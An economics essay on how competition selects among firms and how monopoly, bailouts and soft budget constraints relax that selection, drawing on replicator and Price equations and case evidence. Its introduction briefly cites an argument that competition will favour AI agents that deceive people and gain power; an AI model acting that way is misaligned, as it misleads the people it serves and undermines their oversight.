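# Market power, bailouts and soft budget constraints: when competition stops weeding out weak firms

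## How competition is supposed to select among firms

Market selection is the process by which firms grow, shrink or go out of business according to how well they compete with one another. Economists often compare it with natural selection, and the comparison gives them a reason to expect a competitive industry to be tolerably efficient even when nobody in it plans very well. The process has well-known gaps, however. A monopolist can waste money and still make a profit. A government may pay the debts of a firm whose collapse it fears, and a bank may go on lending to a borrower who will never repay. Economists study these cases in largely separate literatures on market power, soft budget constraints, firms "too big to fail" and zombie firms, but all of them concern what happens to an unfit firm when competition no longer removes it. "Unfit" here means unable to survive on what customers pay,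 and is not a judgement of a firm's worth to society.

How competition is meant to select among firms, and how well it does so when nobody interferes, now matters outside economics too. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among corporations and militaries will favour AI agents that deceive people and gain power. Such an argument holds only to the extent that competition actually selects.

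### Survival without calculation

In the mid-twentieth century, most economists explained firms' behaviour by assuming that managers maximise profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) objected that under uncertainty this assumption does not identify a particular action. Each choice has a range of possible results, and the ranges overlap. If one choice has a higher average result and another a narrower spread, neither can be called "the maximum".

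Alchian's remedy was to ignore the manager's reasoning, at least at first, and look only at results: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear". It makes no difference whether a firm made its profit through analysis, habit or luck. He asked his readers to imagine thousands of travellers setting out from Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing what the travellers think. If the petrol is moved to another road, the traffic changes too, although no traveller has changed course.

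In his business example, wages rise and every employer, when asked, denies having adjusted the workforce. Even so, firms that happen to use less labour per unit of capital have lower costs than the rest after the rise. More of them survive, so the industry ends up using less labour on average even though no firm decided to.

Alchian claimed less for this process than later writers did. A firm needs only to do better than its competitors, so selection yields the best of what firms have tried, which may fall well short of the best possible. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman argued that, whatever governs a firm's decisions, the firm will prosper and expand if they happen to match what a well-informed profit maximiser would do, and will lose resources if they do not. He concluded that economists could treat profit maximisation as a summary of the conditions for survival. Blume and Easley (2007),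 in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace an intermediate position to Stephen Enke, who held in 1951 that selection will leave only firms close to the optimum, provided that firms compete actively and are not isolated monopolies.

Friedman also briefly acknowledged that a firm can keep losing resources and still survive if someone outside supplies more.

### What selection requires

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions under which any population evolves by natural selection, whatever its members are. Members must differ in some trait (variation), descendants must resemble their forebears in that trait (inheritance), and members with different versions of the trait must leave different numbers of descendants (differential success).

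Alchian had already suggested that innovation corresponds to mutation, imitation to heredity and positive profits to natural selection. Variation is easy to establish, since firms differ in almost everything. Alchian pointed out that even imitation adds to it, because a firm that copies a rival badly may stumble on something new. Differential success is also easy to establish, because profits pay for expansion and losses use up the funds a firm needs to continue.

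Inheritance is harder to apply to firms, because they seldom have offspring. Instead, a successful firm usually grows, and its way of doing things then covers more workers, plants and sales. Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, argued that a firm that prospers through one lucky decision passes on nothing unless it repeats that behaviour when it is larger. Rivals also cannot learn much from a success that nobody understood, because they cannot tell which of the firm's habits to copy. Conditions also change, and if the behaviour that pays this year loses money three years later, selection may never favour any behaviour long enough for it to spread.

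Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, treated *routines*, rather than single decisions, as what selection acts on. A routine is a settled way of setting prices, hiring staff, running a production line or choosing research projects. Routines last because people in an organisation tend to go on working as they did before, and a growing firm carries its routines into new plants. Firms also search for better routines. In these models, which Nelson and Winter explored largely by simulation, the more profitable firms tend to drive out the others while the stock of routines keeps changing. Routines are inherited only to a degree, because a takeover, a new chief executive or a wave of departures can break the continuity. Managers can also read about a competitor's methods and adopt them within the year, which has no equivalent in biology.

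### Exit and reallocation

Differences in performance change the make-up of an industry in two ways. One is *exit*, in which a firm closes or goes bankrupt because its performance falls below a minimum called the exit threshold. The other is *reallocation*, in which sales, workers and capital move between firms that stay in business. If an airline loses passengers to a cheaper rival for ten years but stays in business, there has been a lot of reallocation but no exit. The distinction matters because the same policy can stop one and hardly affect the other.

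Evolutionary economists usually write reallocation as a replicator equation, a form that they share with mathematical biology:

ds_i/dt = A · s_i · (f_i − f̄)

Here s_i is firm i's market share, between 0 and 1, and ds_i/dt is the rate at which that share changes. The firm's fitness, f_i, is whatever aspect of its performance customers and investors reward. Economists often measure it by productivity or, with the sign reversed, unit cost. The industry's average fitness, f̄, weights each firm by its share, so f̄ = s_1f_1 + s_2f_2 + …. The coefficient A is *selection strength*, which determines how fast a given gap in fitness changes market shares. Firms with above-average fitness gain share and those below average lose it, and these changes cancel out because shares always add up to one.

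The ratio of any two firms' shares therefore grows at the rate A(f_i − f_j). Suppose that f is the logarithm of productivity, that one firm's f is 0.2 higher than another's (making it about 22% more productive), and that A is 0.5 a year. The ratio then grows by about 10% a year and doubles in seven years. If A is 0.05, doubling takes about 69 years, and if A is zero, the ratio does not change. The simplest form of *relaxed* selection is a fall in A. Selection is *redirected* when A stays high but f comes to measure something other than productivity, such as political connections.

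If each firm's fitness stays constant, average fitness rises at a rate equal to A times the share-weighted variance of fitness across firms. Selection therefore improves an industry of near-identical firms very little, however fierce the competition. Strong selection also tends to eliminate the differences it depends on, unless innovation and faulty copying create new ones.

In the equation, a weak firm's market share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so a model of exit also needs a threshold at which firms close. Alchian put this threshold at zero profit, but in practice firms run losses for years. A firm closes when it runs out of money, and how soon that happens depends on its performance, its reserves and who is willing to top them up.

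### Why the survivor need not be the best firm

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, formally modeled the bankruptcy threshold and reached a conclusion close to the opposite of Friedman's. In their model, an entrepreneur raises money from investors and runs a firm whose earnings fluctuate at random around an average. At every moment he decides how much cash to pay out or keep, and the firm fails when its capital reaches zero. Profit is defined as what investors care about, which is the expected sum of all future payouts, discounted for delay.

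Extra capital earns less and less as it accumulates, so an owner who wants to maximise profit lets capital build up to a certain level and pays out everything above it. Because this cushion against losses never grows past that level, a long enough run of losses eventually exhausts it, and the firm fails in finite time with probability one. If the owner steadily pays out less than the firm earns on average, the cushion grows and the firm has some chance of never failing.

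Investors would finance such a cautious owner if the firm could match the market rate of return, and a firm with unusually good technology can earn more than that. As new cohorts of firms keep arriving, the proportion of profit maximisers among the survivors tends to zero. Dutta and Radner found that Friedman's argument holds only if rivals can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because then no firm can earn more than the market rate.

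How much this matters depends on how long a profit-maximising firm survives. The formulas in the paper's appendix allow a rough calculation for the simplest case, in which the average and the variability of earnings are fixed. If a firm earns one unit a year on average, with a standard deviation of one unit, and its owner discounts the future at 10% a year, the profit-maximising cushion is 2.8 units, and a firm that starts with a full cushion lasts 137 years on average. If the standard deviation is two units, the cushion rises to 5.7 and the expected life drops to less than 28 years. The theorem therefore matters in practice for volatile businesses, whereas a steady business will have changed its products and owners anyway by the time it is expected to fail. Dutta and Radner also considered firms that can raise new money after every crisis. Such a firm may survive through repeated refinancing,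 but if each round costs more than the last, its owner eventually gives up.

Selection can also fail to favour efficient firms when prices change. Blume and Easley explain that Nelson and Winter could derive the dominance of profit maximisers in a model with fixed prices and a technology open to every firm, where one way of operating is the most profitable whatever other firms do. Nelson and Winter themselves noted that the ranking of two routines may change with market conditions. When Blume and Easley let prices respond, the growth of the most profitable firms changed prices, which in turn changed which firms were most profitable. This process need not settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones along the way.

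When firms have market power, competition may not favour those that maximise profit. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer considered a "spiteful" firm that gives up some of its own profit to hurt its rivals more, for example by flooding the market. This lowers its own chances of survival, but it lowers those of its profit-maximising competitors further, so it can outlast them.

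Selection also depends on outside investors. Suppose financial markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. If outside investors had correct expectations, they would never fund a firm that wastes their money, and it would be weeded out before it opened. Investors with mistaken expectations may well fund it. Blume and Easley conclude that the firm's survival then depends on how its backers fare. In complete markets, investors with wrong beliefs tend to lose their wealth. In incomplete markets, optimists can bid up the price of an asset so far that better-informed investors prefer to spend their money now, and the optimists end up holding the wealth.

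Alchian's original claim still largely holds after all this, since it requires only that firms close when they run out of money and that better performance makes running out less likely. But a firm's survival does not by itself show that it is a good firm, as Alchian himself warned with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million Parisians paired off and each pair tossed coins once a second for eight hours a day, stopping when the player who won the first toss lost the lead, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

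### How strong selection is in ordinary markets

Economists can estimate how much selection contributes to an industry's productivity growth by splitting that growth into its sources. Average productivity is the sum of each plant's productivity weighted by its share of output. It can rise because plants improve, because output moves to more productive plants, or because more productive plants open as less productive ones close.

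Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan applied this method to census records of American manufacturing plants in *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (2001). Between 1977 and 1987, output per unit of all inputs combined rose by a little over 10%. Productivity gains within continuing plants, weighted by their 1977 output shares, accounted for 48% of that growth. Net entry, the replacement of closing plants by new ones, accounted for 26%. The movement of output towards plants that were already more productive in 1977 contributed minus 8%, so on this measure the channel that the replicator equation describes did not add to growth. The remaining 34% came from plants that gained both productivity and share. When they used average shares over the decade instead, the contribution of reallocation among continuing plants turned positive, at 10%, and that of net entry stayed at about a quarter.

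The split is an accounting exercise, and it probably understates the effect of competition, since some plants improve only because they fear closure. It also varies greatly between industries. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) attributed almost all of the growth in labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s to net entry, as new shops, many of them belonging to national chains, replaced much less productive ones.

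European evidence suggests that reallocation is weaker still. In *Corporate Performances and Market Selection*, Giulio Bottazzi, Giovanni Dosi, Nadia Jacoby and colleagues (2010) followed manufacturing firms in France and Italy. Productivity differed widely among firms in the same industry, and the differences lasted for years. More productive firms were usually more profitable, as Alchian would expect, but neither productivity nor profitability was strongly related to growth. In 2015, Dosi, Daniele Moschella, Emanuele Pugliese and Federico Tamagni extended the comparison to the United States, Britain, France and Germany. They found that changes in a firm's productivity predicted its growth better than the level of its productivity did, which fits the evidence on American plants that improved and gained share at the same time.

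These results suggest that A is low in much of manufacturing, where selection happens more through exit than through gradual shifts in market share. How much a subsidy or guarantee weakens selection therefore depends on how strong selection already was in that industry. If American states had paid failing shops to stay open in the 1990s, they might have lost most of the productivity growth in retailing. In an industry where customers and capital barely move toward more efficient firms, the same payments would disrupt little reallocation, and almost all the harm would come from keeping open firms that should have closed.

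## What it means for selection on firms to be relaxed

Biologists call selection relaxed when an influence that used to maintain a trait weakens or disappears. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of eyesight in animals that live in lightless caves. Good eyes no longer help these animals survive, so selection on eyesight has relaxed. The animals can still starve or fall ill, so selection as a whole may be as severe as ever.

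Selection on firms can relax only with respect to a particular trait. With rescues, subsidies and monopolies, that trait is usually performance, meaning how well a firm can cover its costs with what its customers pay. Selection on performance has relaxed if the same difference in performance now affects a firm's survival or growth less than it used to.

### Four ways in which selection can change

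Selection can be relaxed by lowering the exit threshold. Suppose firms in an industry usually close after three years of losses at 5% of sales, and the government then starts to cover losses of up to 15% of sales. A firm that loses 10% a year now stays open, while one that loses 20% still closes. Market shares among the profitable firms may keep shifting as before, so the only change in the statistics may be fewer closures among firms that lose money.

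Selection can also relax without anyone rescuing a firm, if the link between performance and growth weakens. Long contracts may tie customers to their suppliers, or hiring and dismissing workers may become more expensive, so that productive firms take market share from the others more slowly. Either change lowers A, the selection strength in the replicator equation.

Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, used American census records to show that businesses had begun to respond less to their own productivity. Since 2000, jobs had moved between businesses at a falling rate in every sector. This could have happened because businesses had become more alike, but productivity gaps within industries had widened, and a given advantage in productivity now brought less growth in employment. Among young high-tech firms, the response had dropped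 to between half and two-thirds of its 1990s peak. The study attributed the decline to rising adjustment costs, which it inferred from models rather than observed directly. It estimated that the weaker response reduced productivity in high-tech manufacturing by up to 2% a year by 2010, although the published version (Decker and colleagues, 2020) called the evidence for a drag only "suggestive". A weak link between productivity and growth also need not be a sign of a problem. Holm (2014) cites several studies which argue that managers of a productive firm may simply prefer not to expand.

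Redirected selection stays strong but favors a different trait, as when a state bank lends most readily to the firms that employ the most people. Farmers similarly feed and shelter their animals, call the vet when they are ill, and then decide which ones breed. Their selection can be very strict, but they do not need geese that fly well. According to the review *Maladaptation in feral and domesticated animals*, relaxed selection for flight may explain why domesticated geese have accumulated protein-altering mutations in genes for oxygen transport.

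Finally, selection can move to another level. A conglomerate may cover a weak division's losses for years, so that the division's survival no longer depends on its own results, but the conglomerate itself can still fail. Investors and states similarly compete through the firms they support. Selection can also move down to the products within a firm, as when a company that no rival threatens still drops its unsuccessful ones.

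One intervention often combines several of these changes. A government that takes over a bankrupt steelmaker lowers the exit threshold, and if it then keeps open only the mills in politically loyal districts, it also redirects selection.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s the geneticist George Price published a formula that separates the effect of selection on a population from every other source of change. It works for firms as well as for animals. As in the replicator equation, s_i is firm i's share of the industry and a bar marks a share-weighted average. Let w_i be the firm's growth factor (its size at the end of a period divided by its size at the start) and z_i its value for some trait, such as output per worker. Then

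Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w·Δz)/w̄

The left side is the change in the industry's average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the share-weighted average of (w_i − w̄)(z_i − z̄). It is positive if firms with more of the trait grow faster, negative if they grow more slowly, and zero if growth has no linear relation to the trait. E(w·Δz) is the average change inside firms, with faster-growing firms weighted more heavily.

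The proof in Frank (2012), *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, requires only a little algebra. By the end of the period, firm i's share is s_i·w_i/w̄ and its trait is z_i + Δz_i. Multiplying these, adding up over all firms and subtracting the old average leaves two sums. The first contains only changes in shares and equals the covariance term, and the second contains only changes inside firms.

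Andersen and Holm (2014), in *The signs of change in economic evolution*, rewrite the covariance term as the intensity of selection multiplied by the variance of the trait. The intensity is the slope of a straight line fitted to firms' relative growth against their trait. A firm that closes has a growth factor of zero. Lowering the exit threshold flattens the slope because some firms that would have closed, mostly those with low trait values, now have positive growth factors. A weaker link between the trait and growth flattens the slope among firms that would have survived anyway. When selection is redirected, the slope for productivity flattens or turns negative, while the slope for another trait, such as headcount, steepens.

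None of this directly affects the other term, which measures learning within firms. If every firm grew at the same rate, the covariance would be zero, but average productivity would still rise by whatever firms learned. Learning matters far more in industry than its counterpart does in biology. Andersen and Holm note that changes within biological lineages are many times smaller than the effect of selection. (Holm describes the method that Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan used to split the productivity growth of American plants as a slight generalisation of Price's equation.) An industry can therefore lose much of its selection and still improve. But some firms improve only because they fear failing, so sheltering them from selection may slow learning as well.

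The equation is an identity, true of any two sets of figures that can be matched up, and its critics have dismissed it as a tautology. Frank agrees that it is a tautology but doesn't think that is a reason to dismiss it, since much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in a more useful form. He agrees that the equation alone cannot be used to follow a population through many rounds of selection, which requires further assumptions about how fast each type grows and whether it changes.

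### Ten periods with and without support

Suppose an industry consists of efficient firms, which produce 120 units per worker, and inefficient firms, which produce 100. Each group starts with half the workers, so average output per worker is 110. Efficient firms grow by a factor of 1.10 each period and inefficient firms by 0.90. A sponsor may raise the inefficient firms' growth factor to 1.05 or 1.15. Assume for now that no firm becomes more productive by learning.

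| Growth factor of inefficient firms | Change in average output per worker, first period | Efficient firms' share after ten periods | Average output per worker after ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (no support) | +1.00 | 88% | 117.6 |
| 1.05 | +0.23 | 61% | 112.3 |
| 1.15 | −0.22 | 39% | 107.8 |

At 1.05 selection still favours the efficient firms, but it works at a little under a quarter of its former speed. At 1.15 it has reversed. The efficient firms grow by 10% a period in all three cases, so somebody who looked only at them would notice nothing wrong. (In a market of fixed size they would notice soon enough, because the supported firms would be taking their customers.)

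If every firm learns enough to add one unit per worker each period, the final averages rise by ten, to 127.6, 122.3 and 117.8. Even the industry in which selection favours inefficient firms ends up more productive than it began. If support at 1.15 also makes the inefficient firms stop learning, the final average is 111.7, and nearly all the progress is lost.

Support of this kind can leave the industry with a backlog of workers in inefficient firms. When the efficient firms have 88% of the workers, little variance remains for selection to act on. At 61% there is more than twice as much, so selection resumes quickly if the support ends. The efficient firms then need nearly eight periods to reach 88%, or about twelve if they start from 39%. The support has set the industry back, but the loss becomes permanent only if something else has changed in the meantime, such as the efficient firms giving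 up and leaving.

Selection at another level is harder to judge by eye. Price's formula applies at every level, since the change inside a group of firms can be split into selection among its members and change within each of them. *From Firms to Computation* (2025), which applies the idea to organisations, notes that competition inside a group may favour selfish strategies while competition between groups favours cooperative ones. For example, a division head who is good at lobbying for budgets may flourish even though such lobbying makes the company shrink.

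Even if the levels agree, selection between groups may be slow. Suppose two investors each own half of the industry in the example. Four-fifths of the careful investor's firms are efficient, against one-fifth of the careless investor's. Each investor pools its firms' earnings and divides them so that all its firms grow at the same rate, which is 1.06 for the careful investor and 0.94 for the careless one. After one period the efficient share of the whole industry rises from 50% to 51.8%, whereas direct competition between firms would have raised it to 55%. The gain is only 36% as large because 36% of the variance in productivity lies between the two portfolios, and selection no longer acts on the variance within them. After ten periods the share is 66%, and it can never pass 80%, the proportion in the careful investor's portfolio. If both investors had held the same mix of firms, competition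 between them would not have raised the efficient share.

### Whether abilities decay under shelter

A sheltered firm may also lose abilities, which would count as a negative contribution to the within-firm learning term. Biologists have studied the equivalent in animals and plants. Lahti and colleagues explain that it is usually clear how a trait will respond to a strong new pressure, but not how it will respond when an old one is removed. The response to removal depends mainly on how much the trait burdens the organism and whether it has other uses.

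Some traits disappear quickly. After a polluted site was cleaned up, the worms living there lost most of their resistance to cadmium within 9 to 18 generations, probably in part because worms that had never been resistant moved in. The altered enzyme that protects resistant *Culex* mosquitoes from insecticide works less well in the nervous system, so these mosquitoes are often at a disadvantage when there is no insecticide. Cavefish seem to lose their eyes partly because the developmental signal that gives them more taste buds also makes their eyes degenerate.

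Other traits last a very long time. California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without snakes for an estimated 70,000 years and have lost almost all their resistance to rattlesnake venom, yet they still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. Arctic ground squirrels, after some three million years without snakes, have neither the resistance nor the recognition. In *Decay of unused characters by selection and drift*, Hall and Colegrave found that laboratory bacteria with no need to swim gradually lost the ability, at a rate that varied with their environment. Lahti and colleagues report that most studies that tested whether selection contributed to such losses found that it did, because the useless trait put its owner at a disadvantage. They add that biologists have rarely measured these disadvantages well enough to predict how fast a trait will decay.

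This suggests that firms lose an ability sooner when maintaining it is a burden on their people. Tight control of spending is unpleasant for managers and staff every day, so it will probably go early once nobody needs it. Engineering skill may survive much longer, since engineers take pride in it and the firm uses it for other things. A little remaining competition could also do much to preserve a firm's abilities. Tammar wallabies can keep their defensive behaviour where only one kind of predator remains, and a company with a monopoly at home may likewise stay alert because it exports. Some losses are easy to undo. Moose that grow up without wolves are less watchful, but mothers who lose calves to returning wolves quickly become vigilant again.

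A chief executive can scrap a routine in a week or copy one from a rival, so the slow accumulation of random mutations has no close counterpart in a company. The biology of relaxed selection is therefore a better guide to which of a firm's abilities are at risk than to how long they will last.

Biologists use the term "soft selection" in a sense unrelated to the economists' soft budget constraint. *Competitive interactions affect introgression and population viability amidst maladaptive hybridization* explains the distinction between hard and soft selection, which goes back to the geneticist Bruce Wallace. Under hard selection, an animal's success depends only on how well it suits its surroundings, while under soft selection it depends on how the animal compares with others competing for a limited number of places. Airlines competing for a fixed number of passengers are under soft selection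 in this sense, even if the competition is fierce and their lenders are strict.

### What a rescue keeps alive

A government rescue may save some parts of a firm, such as the legal company, the owners' stake, the managers' jobs, the plants or the routines, and not others. Under Chapter 11 of American bankruptcy law, a company can keep operating while a court rearranges its debts. Shareholders usually lose most or all of their money and managers may lose their jobs, but the staff go on doing much the same work. In the 2009 rescue of General Motors, the old shareholders lost their stake and the chief executive lost his job, while many of the factories kept running. A failing firm can also cease to exist as a legal company when a rival buys it, even though the rival keeps its plants, workforce and routines.

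To use the Price equation, researchers must first link each firm at the end of the period to an ancestor at the start. Andersen and Holm suggest counting a firm's spin-offs among its descendants and dividing a merged firm between its parents according to their original sizes. Entirely new firms need a separate term. These choices can change the conclusions about selection. Fairchild Semiconductor lost its early lead in microchips, but former employees founded Intel and AMD, so its methods spread even as the company declined. Andersen and Holm see it as a problem that most productivity studies follow whole firms, because selection may act on the routines inside them.

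The unit to follow depends on the claim being examined. If the claim is that competition spreads good methods, the relevant units are routines and plants, and a rescue that replaces the whole board but leaves the factory unchanged relaxes selection on them. If the claim is that fear of failure keeps people careful, the relevant units are owners, lenders and managers, and the same rescue may still leave them with much to fear.

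### Young firms, firms short of cash and firms with political friends

When a government subsidises a two-year-old battery maker whose workers are still learning the job, it lowers the exit threshold and so relaxes selection on current performance. It may not relax selection on how good the firm will eventually be, because without the subsidy the start-ups that survive the first few years might be those with the richest parent companies. Young firms can also look worse than they are. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson studied industries in which they could observe each producer's prices and quantities separately. They found that young producers charge lower prices than established ones, so a measure based on revenue understates how much young firms produce from their inputs. They also found that efficiency and demand affect survival separately,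 and that efficient producers tend to charge less. A subsidy that carries all new entrants through their first five years and then stops could therefore strengthen the link between long-run efficiency and survival. If the subsidy had no end date, weak performance would never force any of them to close.

A solvent firm that is short of cash is a different case. It owns more than it owes but cannot pay this month's wages, perhaps because a large customer is late. A loan on ordinary terms does not change how well the firm must perform to survive, but it removes selection on how much cash the firm happened to have on a bad day. The profit-maximising owner in Dutta and Radner's model is exposed to this kind of accident because he pays out everything above a fixed cash reserve. If such loans prevent good firms from dying by bad luck, they increase the covariance between performance and survival.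 However, solvency depends on what a firm's assets will earn in future, which nobody is sure of in a crisis. One practical test is whether the lender charges enough to cover the risk of not being repaid. A lender that knowingly charges less is subsidising the firm.

Some selection always operates on firms, even when market selection is relaxed. A completely protected firm still has to keep its protector happy, and a firm saved for its political ties has arguably proved its fitness for an environment where a minister's goodwill counts for more than the customers'. Lahti and colleagues similarly note that, in animals, removing one source of selection leaves the others in place. But people who rely on market selection usually want it to favor something in particular, such as low costs or good products, so they need to know which trait covaries with survival. A strong covariance between survival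 and political ties gives them no reason to expect low costs.

It could do so indirectly, if well-connected firms also happened to be efficient. Holm, Andersen and Metcalfe developed a method for cases like this, in which selection acts on several characteristics that tend to occur together. With two traits, the effect of selection on average productivity is

β_p·Var(p) + β_c·Cov(p, c)

where p is productivity, c is the strength of a firm's political connections, and each β measures how much a trait affects relative growth when the other is held constant. Suppose that ministers alone decide who grows, so that β_p is zero and β_c is large. If connected firms are on average more productive, productivity still rises, carried along by a trait that has nothing to do with it. If they are less productive, perhaps because their managers spend their time at the ministry, it falls, even though no minister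 ever set out to punish an efficient firm.

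## Market power and the profits that shelter inefficient firms

A firm with market power can hold its price above cost without losing its customers to a rival. The price its customers pay includes a rent, which is profit above what it takes to keep the firm's resources in their present use. This rent keeps the firm in business without support from the government or a bank, and the firm has to close only when the rent is gone. Until then it has slack, meaning resources that it can waste or spend as it likes without endangering its survival.

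### The least efficient monopolist that can survive

Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of a product at price P, and any firm making it pays a fixed cost of 300 a year. A monopolist earns most by setting its price halfway between 100 and its unit cost. If each unit costs 20 to make, the firm charges 60, sells 40 units and earns 1,600 before the fixed cost, or 1,300 after it. If each unit costs 60, it charges 80, sells 20 and earns 400 before the fixed cost, or 100 after it. At a unit cost of c, the firm earns (100 − c)²/4 before the fixed cost, so it just breaks even when c is about 65. A monopolist that could make each unit for 20 can therefore spend more than three times that and still cover its costs.

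Competition changes that limit by an amount that depends on how the firms compete. The table gives the unit cost above which the firm cannot survive against a rival whose unit cost is 20.

| Market | Highest unit cost the firm can survive |
|---|---|
| No rival | 65.4 |
| A rival, with each firm choosing how much to produce | 34.0 |
| A rival that undercuts any higher price | 20 |

In the second market, both firms bring their output to market and accept the price that results. The inefficient firm sells less than its rival but still sells above its unit cost. In the third, customers buy from whichever firm is cheaper. The rival charges slightly less than the inefficient firm's unit cost (or 60, if that is lower), so the inefficient firm sells nothing at any unit cost above 20 and still owes 300. If both firms had a unit cost of 20, they would push the price down to 20 and both lose money,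 so this market has room for only one firm.

A monopoly shelters an inefficient firm only if other firms cannot enter. William Baumol argued in 1982 that even a single seller may face strict discipline if other firms can enter and leave freely. He called such markets contestable. Suppose an entrant with a unit cost of 20 could rent its plant by the week and win over customers before the established firm changed its price. The entrant would break even at a price of about 23.9. An established firm with a unit cost of 21 must charge 25 to cover its costs, so the entrant could take its whole market. The exit threshold is then back at a unit cost of 20, even though there is never more than one seller.

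Airlines were the standard example of a market where the threat of entry holds down prices, since an airline can quickly move a plane to a different route. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2008), in *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?*, studied routes where the low-cost airline Southwest served both airports but did not yet fly between them. The established airlines cut their fares on these routes, and more than half of Southwest's eventual effect on fares came before it started flying there. The threat of entry holds prices down less where an entrant must first build something it cannot move, such as a mine.

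### Why a firm would use its slack

A firm's ability to survive with high costs does not explain why it would let them rise. The monopolist gains about 40 a year by cutting its unit cost from 20 to 19. A firm in the second market of the table, with the same unit cost as its rival, gains only about 36 from the same cut because it sells fewer units. An owner who wants profit therefore has, if anything, slightly more reason to cut costs when there is no competition.

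John Hicks suggested in 1935 that monopolists want things besides profit. Maximizing profit takes effort, and a monopolist can skip some of it, so Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". In 1966 Harvey Leibenstein named the gap between what a firm gets out of its inputs and what it could get X-inefficiency. In one of his examples, workers at an Egyptian oil refinery had for years produced twice as much as workers at another half a mile away, until new managers at the less productive refinery began to close the gap with the same staff. Leibenstein thought that competition motivates people to close such gaps, but he did not say how. Backus (2020), in *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, recounts that George Stigler objected in 1976 to this use of "motivation" in place of economic reasoning.

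Later economists supplied the reasoning by distinguishing managers from owners. In a 1983 model by Oliver Hart, owners see profits but not how hard their managers work. When costs fall across an industry, a manager can reach the usual profit with less effort. Firms run by their owners respond to lower costs by producing more, which pushes the price down, so managers at other firms can't cut their effort as much. Managers therefore slack off less as the number of owner-run competitors grows. David Scharfstein showed in 1988 that the result can reverse if managers care enough about extra pay.

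In Klaus Schmidt's 1997 model, competition lowers profits and makes the firm more likely to go bankrupt, so the manager has a reason to work harder to avoid losing the job. But competition can also reduce what the owner gains from lower costs, and the owner may then offer the manager a smaller bonus for achieving them. Schmidt could not say in general which effect is larger.

### Takeovers as a second selector

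Even if customers cannot go elsewhere, somebody may buy the firm and dismiss its managers. The monopolist with a unit cost of 60 makes 100 a year and would make 1,300 at a unit cost of 20. A buyer who pays a price based on the 100 and then cuts the waste earns the difference. Market power thus creates the gain that attracts the buyer, as Henry Manne's 1965 work on the "market for corporate control" implies. Hostile takeovers usually replace the manager, as *Playing It Safe* (2014) points out, so the prospect of one can discipline a manager who has nothing to fear from competitors. Such takeovers replace managers but leave the company and its plants in place.

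Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested what happens when the threat of takeover recedes. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed "business combination" laws, which made a hostile bidder wait three to five years before merging with its target or selling the target's assets. Raiders often financed their bids by selling those assets, so the laws made takeovers harder. A state's law applies to companies incorporated there, wherever their plants are. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two plants in New York, one owned by a company incorporated in Delaware and one by a company incorporated in California, before and after Delaware passed its law in 1988. A local recession would affect both plants, but Delaware's law protected only the managers of the Delaware company.

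Using census records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that wages in firms protected from takeovers rose by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for white-collar workers. The yearly chance that a firm would close or sell a plant fell by about two percentage points, from an average of 9%. Managers also opened and bought fewer plants, so firms did not grow. Firms' productivity fell by about one percentile within their industry, and their return on capital fell by about 0.8 points. They concluded that the average manager prefers Hicks's quiet life to building an empire.

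Legal scholars doubt that the laws protected anybody who was not already protected. *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (2014) argues that boards already had a stronger defence in the poison pill, which lets a company dilute a hostile bidder's stake by selling cheap shares to the other shareholders. The paper also criticises the finance studies for omitting important variables and for errors about which states passed laws and when. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, add that for many firms the laws were not an outside event. Bertrand and Mullainathan themselves noted that Greyhound's executives had all but written the Arizona statute. *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, a re-analysis with newer statistical methods, found little evidence that the laws reliably affected firms.

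These criticisms also weaken *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, which used the same laws and found that performance fell, and wages, overheads and input costs rose, only in industries with little competition. This pattern would make sense if either strong competition or the threat of takeover were enough to keep a firm efficient. But if the laws changed little, something else must have caused it.

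### What foreign ore did to the Minnesota mines

The strongest case for slack comes from an industry that lost its shelter within a few years. For nearly a century, the iron mines around the Great Lakes sold to nearby steelmakers without foreign competition, because ore is cheap at the mine and expensive to ship. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz 2005) reports that in the late 1970s, Brazilian ore delivered to Chicago would have cost over 20% more than local ore. After steel production collapsed in Europe and America, the price of Brazilian ore dropped, and by the early 1980s it would have cost over 20% less.

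Output per hour in the American mines barely changed in the 1970s, then doubled between 1980 and 1987. Output per unit of materials and capital also rose. In Canada, the productivity of all inputs combined increased by almost half between 1981 and the late 1980s. Technology had changed little, and investment in new equipment was at a record low.

The work rules had changed. Before the crisis, machine operators could not carry out simple repairs and had to wait for the repair staff, who were split into nearly thirty job classifications and could do only the repairs assigned to their own. With a quarter of Minnesota's mines idle, miners and unions gave up many of these restrictions. At the largest mine, the repair staff fell from about half the workforce to a quarter, while total employment halved and output returned to its earlier level.

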